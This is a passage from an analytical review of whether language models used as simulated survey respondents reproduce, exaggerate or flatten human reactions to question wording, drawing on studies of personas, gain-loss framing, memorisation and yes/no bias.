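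Llama reacted far more strongly to the labels than people did. Partial eta squared grows roughly with the square of an effect, so Llama's figure corresponds to an effect about eight times the human one relative to the spread of the ratings. Some of that difference may come from a narrower spread in Llama's ratings, since Hoq and Weninger set the temperature to zero. Yet even Llama, the least accurate model, got much of the pattern right, and its changes correlated with people's at 0.72.

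A credibility label gives readers new information, so this experiment too does not test emotional wording directly. A factorial survey, in which respondents rate short descriptions with several randomly varied details, comes a little closer. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026) took two such surveys about the ideal family, with 5,186 respondents in China and 5,906 in the United States. They gave the original descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and English and Chinese versions of DeepSeek, using personas based on the real respondents.

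The models broadly reproduced the direction and order of the human effects. Like people, they gave higher ratings to families with better communication, more respect in the community and higher incomes. This held in two quite different countries, which supports the position. But the simulated respondents' ratings varied too little, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6 among people, and they gave too much weight to harmony and respect. Both words have positive connotations, so a model might overreact to their tone, but it might equally have learned an idealised picture of family life. The experiment can't separate these explanations because changing the level of harmony changes the family being described as well as the wording.

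The simulations also missed differences between men and women found in the human surveys. GPT-4 had similar trouble when Cui and colleagues reran a large set of psychology experiments. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, according to *The AI interviewer*. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for example when a loaded word influences Republicans more than Democrats. Bickley reports that GPT-4's accuracy in the 70 survey experiments was broadly good across demographic groups, although somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The evidence that models reproduce wording effects is therefore stronger for average reactions than for differences between groups.

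### Personas built from two-hour interviews

If the trouble with subgroups comes from thin personas, richer ones should help. The most ambitious attempt to supply them is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose updated version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on topics ranging from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants then answered the core of the GSS, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's responses were over time.

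Park and colleagues simulated each participant with several prompts. One contained only demographic facts, while the fullest contained the interview transcript and the person's other survey answers. On GSS questions that the prompt did not include, the demographic version matched the person's answer 60.4 percent of the time, hardly better than always choosing the sample's most common answer (59.3 percent). The fullest version matched 72.8 percent of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

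In a test with 200 participants, a simulation built only from demographics also agreed more often with a simulation that had no information about the person (75 percent) than with the actual person (61 percent). With the interview and survey answers added, it agreed more often with the person (73 percent) than with the uninformed simulation (64 percent). Richer personas evidently carry information that the usual list of age, sex and party leaves out.

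The five experiments tested, for example, how a person's apparent intentions affect blame and how fairness affects emotional reactions. Across them, the effects in the fullest simulation correlated at 0.92 with those among participants. For the original 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, *AI-generated survey data* gives a correlation of 0.98. The difference hardly matters, because a correlation from only five experiments is very uncertain. By the usual approximation, 0.92 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

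The effect sizes were much further off than in the archive of 70 experiments. The median simulated effect was 8.2 times the human one with demographic personas and 4.9 times with the interview and survey answers combined. These effects are measured in standard deviations, so a narrow spread of simulated answers inflates them. On the GSS, answers from demographic personas had 70 percent of the human spread. If the same was true in the experiments, the narrower spread would explain a factor of about 1.4 and leave most of the exaggeration unexplained.

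One of the five experiments had no detectable effect on people (0.04 standard deviations). Simulations using demographic personas showed a significant effect of 0.23, and those using personas built from survey answers alone showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, −0.16. Only the simulations that included an interview matched people in showing no significant effect. This is encouraging for rich personas, but it comes from a single experiment. Many wording changes have effects this small on people, and the study provides little evidence about them because Park and colleagues chose experiments in which about 1,000 participants would be enough to detect the expected effect.

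### The missing direct replications

The obvious test would be to give simulated respondents the two welfare wordings and compare the gap in their answers with the human gap of about 44 points. No published study, including the Artificial Societies Benchmark, seems to have reported that comparison.

Some other projects come close to testing a change of wording. *SocioVerse* (2025) simulated an American election survey that asks about federal spending on "welfare programs" and, two questions later, on "aid to the poor". Each simulated respondent has both items in the same questionnaire, so this is not a split-ballot experiment. Park and colleagues had real and simulated answers to a GSS questionnaire, but they scored how often the two agreed on each question, not how far a change of wording moves the answers. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models judged whether people in financial difficulty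 should receive more public assistance. The study varied an emotion induced in the model and kept the wording of the question the same.

The evidence is similar for "forbid" and "allow". Tjuatja and colleagues tested this contrast among other response biases, but they compared the models with the pattern found in earlier human research rather than asking a new human sample the same pairs of questions. Their test can therefore show whether a model's answers shift in the expected direction, but it can't give an effect ratio for each question.

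This is a serious gap in the case for reproduction. The welfare experiment is easy to run on a model, the human results go back four decades, and the GSS offers ten other pairs of wordings for comparison. Until someone publishes such a test with personas from a matching year, the claim that models reproduce reactions to loaded terms depends on results for messages, labels and descriptions.

### Recall of published experiments

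Even a perfect match on "welfare", a simulated gap of 44 points, might reflect what researchers have written about the gap. Textbooks and articles have described the experiment many times, often with the percentages, and models have probably trained on some of them. The same objection applies to most famous experiments.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for memorisation using five classic experiments, each in a textbook version and a new version with the same structure but invented content. Bose ran both versions with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. If a model simply repeats a memorised result, the effect should be strongest when the prompt names the experiment and uses the familiar text, and should weaken with new content.

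The experiment closest to question wording tests gain and loss framing, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981 with a story about a disease outbreak. A programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 people is the same as one under which 400 will certainly die. Most people choose the certain programme over a gamble when the options are described in lives saved, but prefer the gamble when they are described in deaths. The share choosing the certain programme differs by about 0.50, or 50 percentage points, between the two wordings. The table gives the same difference for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

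| Prompt | Textbook scenario | New scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment not named | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Experiment named | 0.619 | 0.787 |
| Experiment named, sceptical persona | −0.319 | −0.456 |

The results do not fit simple recall of published answers. Naming the experiment made a very large difference, but the effect was larger on the new scenario, which had no published figure to repeat. Bose warns that this doesn't rule out a looser kind of memory. The model may have learned that framing experiments are supposed to produce a gap between gains and losses, and followed that pattern more freely when it knew no particular answer. Or its answers may have changed because the prompt revealed that it was being tested. Bose has not yet tried giving the model the wrong name for an experiment, which would help separate these explanations. Bose also used only one scenario for each version and ran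 the framing test on only one model, so the larger effect on new content is only suggestive.

The models' conformity looked more like memory of the original experiment. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone before them had done so. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group unless the prompt named the experiment. When it did, the model conformed in 83.3 percent of trials on the textbook task but only 39.2 percent on a new one. When the prompt both named the experiment and described an agreeable person, Llama 3.3 conformed in 46.2 percent of trials on the textbook task and 3.8 percent on the new one.

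Memory cannot be the whole explanation either. The sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing project because one has already paid for it, is as common in textbooks as Asch's lines. Yet the model showed practically no sunk cost effect in any version, even when the effect was named.

The first row of the framing table may matter most for simulated surveys, because an ordinary survey prompt doesn't name an experiment either. In that condition, the framing effect was close to zero even with the familiar text. The model chose the certain option almost every time under both framings, which left little room for a difference. A persona described as sceptical and independent-minded brought the share down to about half, but a human-sized effect still didn't appear. So in this test, the lack of an effect weakens the case for reproduction more than the objection that models recall famous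 results. Gain and loss framing is related to emotional wording but not the same thing, and these personas were one-sentence descriptions of temperament, so a fuller persona reacting to a word like "welfare" might come closer to the human effect.

The best reply to the recall objection comes from experiments whose results GPT-4 could not have seen, and so could not have retrieved. Hewitt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies, slightly above the figure for the full archive. In the *Nature* version, the correlation also remained high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted before GPT-4's training data ended.

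The model may still have relied on patterns from many similar experiments, which is close to the script that Bose describes. This is acceptable for forecasting, since experienced social scientists do much the same. It matters more when simulated respondents stand in for people, because the model may get the average right and still shift the wrong personas' answers.

None of this rules out that a model learned the welfare question's results in training, since they are about as widely published as any in survey research. Less famous GSS pairs, such as "halting the rising crime rate" and "law enforcement", would make a better test, especially if the prompt leaves out the survey's name. A loaded term that entered politics after the model's training ended would be better still. Researchers could record the simulated effect before putting both wordings to people, much as Bafna and colleagues did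 with GPT-4.1's predictions for single wordings. But a model that had never seen the term would have to infer its connotations from its parts or from the rest of the question, so a failure to reproduce the effect might show only that the term was too new.

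## The case that models exaggerate wording effects

Simulations that reproduce the pattern of human reactions often exaggerate their size. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones in the 70 American survey experiments. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, by Geonwoo Bang, Dongho Kim and Moohong Min, reports greater exaggeration in a simulation of an experiment on attitudes to federal spending. Its results are the best evidence of exaggeration because the study measured human and simulated effects on the same scale. However, the experiment gave people a whole argument to read and did not test single loaded words.

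### A senator's arguments about spending

Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, ran the original experiment in December 2011 with 3,318 American adults. Everyone said whether federal spending on crime, terrorism, health care, economic stimulus and aid to the poor should increase, decrease or stay the same. About a quarter, the control group, read nothing beforehand. The others first read short conservative arguments about the first four subjects, attributed to an unnamed senator. The terrorism argument recalled the September 11 attacks, warned that "innocent people can be killed while traveling to visit family" and called for more searches of suspicious passengers.

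Parts of that text are emotional, but it also contains reasons and a policy proposal, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the emotional words.

People reacted only slightly to the arguments. On a 0-to-100 scale, the stimulus argument moved answers about stimulus spending by 5.5 points in the senator's direction, and the terrorism argument moved answers about terrorism spending by 4.0. The effects for health care (2.2 points) and crime (1.7) were too small to distinguish clearly from zero. No argument moved answers about aid to the poor by more than about 1.2 points.

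Bang, Kim and Min used Qwen and Gemma to simulate 400 respondents for each argument, and compared them with human data from a probability panel and Mechanical Turk. The demographic personas gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and the richer personas added traits described below. The table shows the average effect of an argument on answers about its own subject, measured in standard deviations of the human answers. The correlation covers all twenty combinations of argument and spending question.

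| | Average effect | Effect ratio | Correlation with human effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | | |
| Qwen, demographic personas | 0.64 | 6.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, richer personas | 0.39 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, demographic personas | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, richer personas | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.70 |

Chance in the human sample is unlikely to explain ratios of this size. Even the largest effects in Hopkins and Mummolo's original data, for terrorism and stimulus, were about 0.17 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of Qwen's average effect with demographic personas. The narrow spread of simulated answers can't explain them either, because every effect is measured in human standard deviations.

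The exaggeration might also have arisen because the simulated control groups already answered differently from people. To check this, Bang, Kim and Min calculated an adjustment that made the simulated control group match human percentages, then applied it to the simulated groups that had read an argument. They set the adjustment using only the control group, so it contained no information about how people react to the arguments. This calibration did not reduce the exaggeration. With demographic personas, Qwen's ratio rose from 6.3 to 6.8 and Gemma's from 4.4 to 4.7.

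These simulations estimated the size of effects less accurately than a prediction that no argument would have any effect. The typical error (root mean square) across the twenty effects was 0.44 standard deviations for Qwen with demographic personas. The best result was 0.15, for Gemma with richer personas. Predicting no effect would have given an error of roughly 0.07, based on the figures Hopkins and Mummolo published.

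### Publics that are too consistent

The same study found a broader fault that may explain part of the overreaction. On three American surveys, simulated respondents with demographic personas gave answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, that were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in people's.

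Real voters are less consistent in their views than simulated ones. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged hold views that follow consistently from an ideology. Simulated respondents behave as if nearly everyone were politically engaged. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the study, produced the most extreme results, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have encouraged consistency.

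A formula that Hopkins and Mummolo use suggests how too much consistency could lead to overreaction. In it, an attitude is a sum of considerations, each multiplied by a weight, and a frame changes the weights. Suppose fear of an attack counts as +1 in favour of counterterrorism spending. An argument that doubles the weight of that fear raises the total by 0.1 if the fear is one of ten considerations weighted 0.1 each, but by 0.5 if it is one of two weighted 0.5 each. A persona that consists of a party label and a few demographic facts may resemble the second case.

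The richer personas were meant to supply what the labels leave out. Each simulated person received a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values, such as tradition and security, and some lasting disagreements with their own party. A prompt might say that on taxes the person was "noticeably more conservative" than most people who shared their general politics. The program drew these traits at random, without using any real respondent's answers. Bang, Kim and Min then made each persona's most likely answers even more likely, so that it would give much the same replies if asked again.

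These personas reduced the exaggeration by 30 to 40 percent. After sharpening and calibration, the effects were somewhat larger than those in the table, at 0.48 standard deviations on Qwen and 0.38 on Gemma, or about four to five times the human effect.

The extra disagreements may not have caused the improvement. On this survey, Gemma's opinions were 2.0 times as correlated as people's, compared with 1.6 times for Qwen's, yet Gemma reacted less to the arguments. If excess consistency were the main cause of the exaggerated reactions, Gemma should have reacted more. The richer personas were also much longer, so the senator's argument made up a smaller part of the prompt. Bang, Kim and Min ruled out an effect of length in their consistency tests by adding irrelevant details such as hobbies, but their framing test has no such control.

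Making answers more random can also shrink an effect, but it makes simulated people switch sides too often. A higher temperature lowered the calibrated effect with demographic personas from 0.69 to 0.55 standard deviations on Qwen, but made almost no difference on Gemma. Bang, Kim and Min compared two sets of answers from the same Qwen personas, using the usual remedies, such as higher temperatures and invented life stories. The personas switched sides on 15 to 18 percent of questions, while real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched on 8 percent. A smaller wording effect obtained this way would come from simulated people who had no stable opinion.

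### Answering "no" to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models directly with people on a smaller change of wording. The news site 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Someone who would help should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The models tended to answer "no" to both, which means not helping under the first wording and helping under the second.

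*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems. The second used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas with 474 new participants. Wording affected people's answers somewhat and the models' answers far more. A third study found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In a preprint of the work, Cheung and colleagues report that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no".

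The results contain two biases, and only one is clearly an exaggeration. People tend to prefer doing nothing to taking an action that might cause harm, and the models showed this preference more strongly. The models also preferred the word "no", but the human participants did not. Dividing the models' effect by a human effect near zero would give a very large ratio, but that ratio would not mean the models had exaggerated a human bias.

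In the fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that, in this case, the biases come from post-training as a chatbot rather than from the original training text.

Newer models differ in how they respond to reversed questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google twenty moral dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether the model opposed it. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in other tests replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang could therefore separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for its position or for the verdict it expresses.

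On a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning turned off. The word "no" accounted for −0.70, and its position as the last option for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08, which would pass most tests, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for agreeing with whatever the question proposed. Huang did not set out to compare the models with people, so these figures show how much models differ from one another but not how far they exaggerate wording effects.

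Reversing a question is more like changing "forbid" to "allow" than changing "welfare" to "assistance to the poor". None of these studies shows how the models would respond if only the question's emotional tone changed, not its direction.

### Lives saved and lives lost

A framing gap can be very large without being an exaggeration. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models a choice between a safe option and a gamble. Each scenario put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved all or none. Each scenario appeared once with the outcomes described as gains ("200 people are saved") and once with them described as losses ("400 people will die").

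In one condition the models saw only the scenario. In others they could first read two, three or four cards with more details about the options, such as costs and timing. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
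| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students at Penn State University. In decisions made after reading at most one card, the students chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording, a gap of 19 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The six models' gaps without cards were 1.4 to 4.2 times as large, so all six would seem to exaggerate the effect of wording.

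Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the sizes of the human and model effects, with good reason. The students saw the disease outbreak and the reserve fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, and the gains always came first. Their 19-point gap therefore reflects the subject and order of the questions as well as the wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic version of the outbreak problem, the human gap was about 50 points. Against that benchmark, the ratios of model gap to human gap would run from 0.5 to 1.6, and two of the six models would react less than people. The study shows that these models are very sensitive to gain and loss framing, but it doesn't establish whether they are more sensitive than people.

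The cards reduced the gap in most models, though GPT-4o-mini's gap was slightly larger with four cards than with none. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. The smaller gaps therefore may not mean that a survey question with more background would be safer.

The outbreak scenario worded as "400 people will die for certain" comes closest to emotional wording. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option 73 and 66 percent of the time in that scenario, compared with at least 96 percent in every other. The mention of certain deaths may have affected the answers in a way that lost equipment did not. The scenario is also nearly identical to the textbook problem, which could explain the difference instead. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which explanation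 is right.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier and answered without personas or a separate reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of twenty models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models reacted to the frame and reasoning models did not. Large framing gaps may therefore be specific to particular kinds of model.

### A single term in a Korean survey

*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, by Howard Kim and Keuntae Cho, reports that an even smaller change in wording moved answers by tens of percentage points. When the question about short-form video named particular services instead of using the term "OTT", the share of personas who reported using such video rose from 31.6 to 76.8 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 52.9 to 81.3 percent for EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG. The personas and the other questions stayed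 the same.

The increase for EXAONE is less certain because Kim and Cho discarded 13 to 15 percent of its replies because they were in the wrong format. In the worst case, the true increase could be as small as 11 points for EXAONE and 41 for Gemini.

The study had no human comparison group, so it can't be used to calculate the ratio of model to human effects. It also didn't test emotion words, since "OTT" is a technical term and the new wording made the question clearer without making it warmer or more hostile.

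The real survey offers a rough check on Gemini. With the original wording, about 62 percent of Koreans already reported using short-form video, if people who used no OTT service count as non-users. Clearer wording could have raised that by at most 38 points, less than Gemini's rise of 45. By this estimate, Gemini overreacted, but EXAONE may not have. The comparison is only suggestive, because the personas weren't weighted to match the population, and Kim and Cho say their data can't identify how people would have reacted.

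Gemini's large shift came from its answers to the original question. It seems to have taken "OTT" literally, as subscription services like Netflix, while most Koreans evidently understood the intended meaning. A model that took "welfare" to mean only cash benefits could overreact in the same way.

### Would one scaling factor fix it?

Exaggeration would do little harm if it were uniform. If every simulated effect were six times too large, a researcher could divide by six. A pollster who only wanted to know which of two wordings was less loaded could use the uncorrected results, since uniform exaggeration wouldn't change the order.

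No single correction factor fits both models in the spending experiment. With demographic personas, Qwen's average effect was 6.3 times the human effect and Gemma's was 4.4 times, although the personas and arguments were the same. Dividing Gemma's effect by 6.3 would give 0.07 standard deviations, about 30 percent below the human effect. The models that Hoq and Weninger tested on political headlines differed even more. GPT-5.2's reaction to credibility labels was close to the human size, while Llama 3.2's was about eight times too large.

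A separate factor for each model might work better. If a model exaggerated every effect by the same factor, its effects would correlate perfectly with the true human ones, and only chance would lower the measured correlation. Qwen's correlation of 0.85 is high enough that one factor might work fairly well across the twenty effects in this experiment. Gemma's correlation was 0.59 against the same human data, so chance in the human sample can't explain the difference between the two models. Even the best straight-line correction of Gemma's effects would leave about two thirds of the variation in the human effects unexplained (1 − 0.59², or 0.65).

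The factor also depends on the prompt. Richer personas lowered Qwen's ratio from 6.3 to 3.8, so a researcher who improved the personas but kept the old factor would underestimate the effects. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, paraphrasing the scenarios changed the framing gap without cards by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. For the most sensitive models, a factor measured on one version of a question might be badly wrong for another.

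Different results from the same simulated survey can also need different corrections. On the spending questions, Qwen overstated the gap between Democrats and Republicans by a factor of about 1.6 and the effect of the arguments by a factor of more than six. Someone using the simulation to compare the two would therefore overrate wording relative to party by a factor of about four. Li and Ji similarly found that the mismatch between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the effects were was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred what people would do from what they would say.

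A scaling factor can't correct every error. Cheung and colleagues found no preference for "no" in people, and dividing a model's preference would shrink it but not remove it. Dividing also can't reverse an effect's direction, and Huang's results differ in direction as well as size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong preference for "no", while the later Sonnet 5 had a slight preference for "yes".

The factors in these studies come from arguments and headlines, not from loaded terms. Even if every simulated persona changed its answer between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", a gap of 100 points, dividing that gap by Qwen's factor of 6.3 would give only about 16 points, far below the human gap of 44.

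## The case that models flatten or misdirect wording effects

The third view is that models often fail to react to wording changes that shift people's answers, or react in the wrong direction. An early source is the 2023 study by Tjuatja and colleagues, published in final form in 2024. All nine models it tested are now out of date, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. Its design is still useful because it used real survey questions and tested placebo changes alongside meaningful ones.

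Tjuatja and colleagues made 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions from the American Trends Panel, a regular Pew Research Center survey of American adults. In 739 pairs, the modification was one that earlier research had found to change people's answers. It invited agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that..."), swapped "allow" for "forbid", reversed the order of the answers, added a "don't know" option, or added or removed a middle option. The other 1,839 pairs tested placebo changes, either typing errors or one of two ways of scrambling the letters inside words.

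Six of the models were Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, each in a base version and a post-trained chat version. The other three were two versions of GPT-3.5 and Solar, a further-trained version of the largest Llama 2. Each model answered every version of a question 50 times. The prompt contained only the question and an instruction to reply with the letter of an answer. It did not include a persona.

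### Forty questions about allowing and forbidding

Of the five meaningful changes, swapping "allow" for "forbid" is the closest to using a loaded term, although people's reaction to the swap may come more from indifference than from how harsh "forbid" sounds. For each of 40 question pairs, Tjuatja and colleagues subtracted the share of answers in favour of forbidding something from the share against allowing it. People oppose permission more readily than they support a ban, so a model that reacted as they do would get a positive number.

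The table shows the averages for Llama 2. The paper gives no unit, but a count out of 50 answers could not reach 60, so the numbers are presumably percentage points.

| Size of Llama 2 | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −60.4 | −7.1 |
| 13 billion parameters | −55.1 | −7.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | −42.2 | +4.0 |

All three base models shifted strongly in the wrong direction, while the chat versions' shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The base models may have been favoring "yes" rather than reacting to the word "forbid." A model that answered "yes" 80 percent of the time, whatever the question, would score −60, because it would oppose allowing something in 20 percent of cases and support forbidding it in 80 percent. "Yes" was also answer A in the published examples, so a preference for the first letter could produce the same score. The smallest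 base model also rarely gave a usable answer, taking about 7,000 attempts to produce 50 valid letters.

Switching between "allow" and "forbid" moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers 25 points in the human direction, close to the 21-point gap in Rugg's 1940 experiment. But one method of scrambling letters in the same questions moved its answers by 23 points. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned anything about how people react to "forbid".

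Some of the 40 pairs also changed more than the verb. In one example from the preprint by Tjuatja and colleagues, the original question is whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, and the modified question is whether to forbid companies from using it to track their employees' attendance. Someone could consistently accept the first use and forbid the second. No human sample answered these pairs, so the study could only compare the models with a general tendency in older research. It tested the direction of the shifts and can't give an effect ratio.

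No model matched the human pattern across all five changes, and every model reacted to some of the placebo changes. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest, with significant shifts in the human direction on everything except allow/forbid. Post-training made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to reworded questions but more sensitive to typing errors and scrambled letters. Where a placebo change significantly affected both a base model and its chat version, the chat version reacted more in 21 of 27 cases, and its effects were 68 percent larger on average. However, adding or removing a middle option also moved the chat versions more, by 20 to 26 points compared with at most 12 for the base models.

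Tjuatja and colleagues expected models to react more to wording when they were uncertain, as some earlier research had found in people, but saw no consistent relationship. This criticism of the models is weaker, because Krosnick and Schuman's review of 27 experiments found little sign of such a relationship in people either.

Results for newer models are mixed. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that changing the order of the options could dramatically alter a simulated population's answers, but in the Artificial Societies Benchmark, three of the models hardly reacted to a reversed order. These results concern the format of a question, so they don't show how current models react to a loaded term.

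### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compared models with people. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. In one scenario, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him".

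The researchers randomly gave the original or the reworded scenarios to 374 Americans, who rated each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, the version of Llama trained on psychology experiments, received the same instructions and some example ratings. The table shows how much the average rating of a scenario changed with the rewording, regardless of direction.

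| | Average shift | Share of the human shift |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.18 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 19% |

People's rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People's rating of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35 when "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully". GPT-4o-mini gave both versions almost the same favorable rating, 3.86 and 3.81.

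Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

The evidence is stronger for the two GPT models than for Llama and Centaur. Schröder and colleagues also measured the correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios, which was 0.54 for people, 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for Centaur. After a correction for multiple tests, the correlations for Llama and Centaur were not significantly different from the human one, but a separate regression analysis found that the rewording affected both models differently from people.

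These results show flattening, but they don't show that the models resist emotional language. Shaming an elder and shaving an elder are different acts, so even a calm respondent would rate them differently. A test of emotional wording would keep the act the same and describe it more warmly or more harshly. The models seem to have rated each sentence by what it resembled, and a model that does this could react too little to a changed fact and too much to a loaded word.

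The models might also have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", since chatbots often have to guess what a user meant. The instructions said that surprising words were not errors, but a model may not have followed them. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better on these scenarios.

### Reasoning models and gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 language models and 360 Americans. They found that gain and loss framing strongly affected ordinary conversational models but barely affected reasoning models, which are trained, often on a great deal of mathematics, to work through a problem before answering.

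But their framing changed the outcomes as well as the wording, whereas the two versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem describe the same outcomes. One choice was between an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. In the loss version, the same sums were losses. The gamble's average result was a gain of 4,000 in the first version and a loss of 4,000 in the second, so someone who went by averages would take the gamble in the first and avoid it in the second.

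Ge and colleagues therefore counted respondents as consistent if they switched choices between the two versions. If *g* is the share who choose the gamble when the question involves winnings and *l* is the share who choose it when the question involves losses, inconsistency is the absolute difference between *g* and 1 − *l*. It is 0 for a model that always gambles on winnings and never on losses, and 1 for a model that always takes the certain option.

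By this measure, people were much closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones. The result suggests that conversational models exaggerate framing effects and that reasoning models get them about right, but some of people's apparent consistency may be disagreement. A crowd that split evenly on both versions would also have an inconsistency of 0, because 0.5 equals 1 − 0.5. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of risky choice to the human answers, people's choices between losses came out close to random.

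The reasoning models' actual choices did not resemble people's. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary person who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. For people, that correlation was 0.14. No leading model's choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42. *Sparks of Rationality* similarly found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3 showed little of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

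Comparisons within families of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. If so, the result may not apply to loaded terms, because a model can calculate which of two gambles is worth more but not whether "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" deserve the same answer.

Other recent tests show that many models still react strongly to gain and loss wording. The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested had gaps of 27 to 79 points when they saw only the scenario. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between gain and loss wording changed seven models' recommendations in 32 percent of 6,644 cases. Most of these changes were between "uncertain" and a definite answer.

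### Answers in a narrow band

A simulation can also flatten wording effects because its answers stay within a narrow part of the scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-item questionnaire about work, using personas based on real Lithuanian employees. A typical real employee's answers varied across items with a standard deviation of 1.19, compared with 0.79 for a typical simulated employee.

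In pilot runs, several models tended to choose the middle of the scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore told the models to use the full range and not to give answers just because they sounded respectable. The narrower spread remained even with this instruction.

Compression could shrink a wording effect. Suppose people average 2 on a five-point scale under one wording and 4 under another, a gap of 2 points. If every simulated answer is two thirds as far from the midpoint of 3 as the corresponding human answer, the averages become 2.33 and 3.67. The gap falls to 1.33, and the effect ratio is 0.67.

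The same thing can happen with a three-answer question. If 80 percent of simulated respondents say that spending is "about right" under both wordings, the share saying "too little" can differ by at most 20 points. That simulation could not reproduce the human gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", which averaged about 44 points from 1984 to 2004.

But a narrower spread of answers shrinks a wording effect only if the averages for the two wordings also move closer together. If every simulated respondent gave exactly the human average for the wording they saw, answers within each group would not vary at all, yet the gap between the groups would still be correct.

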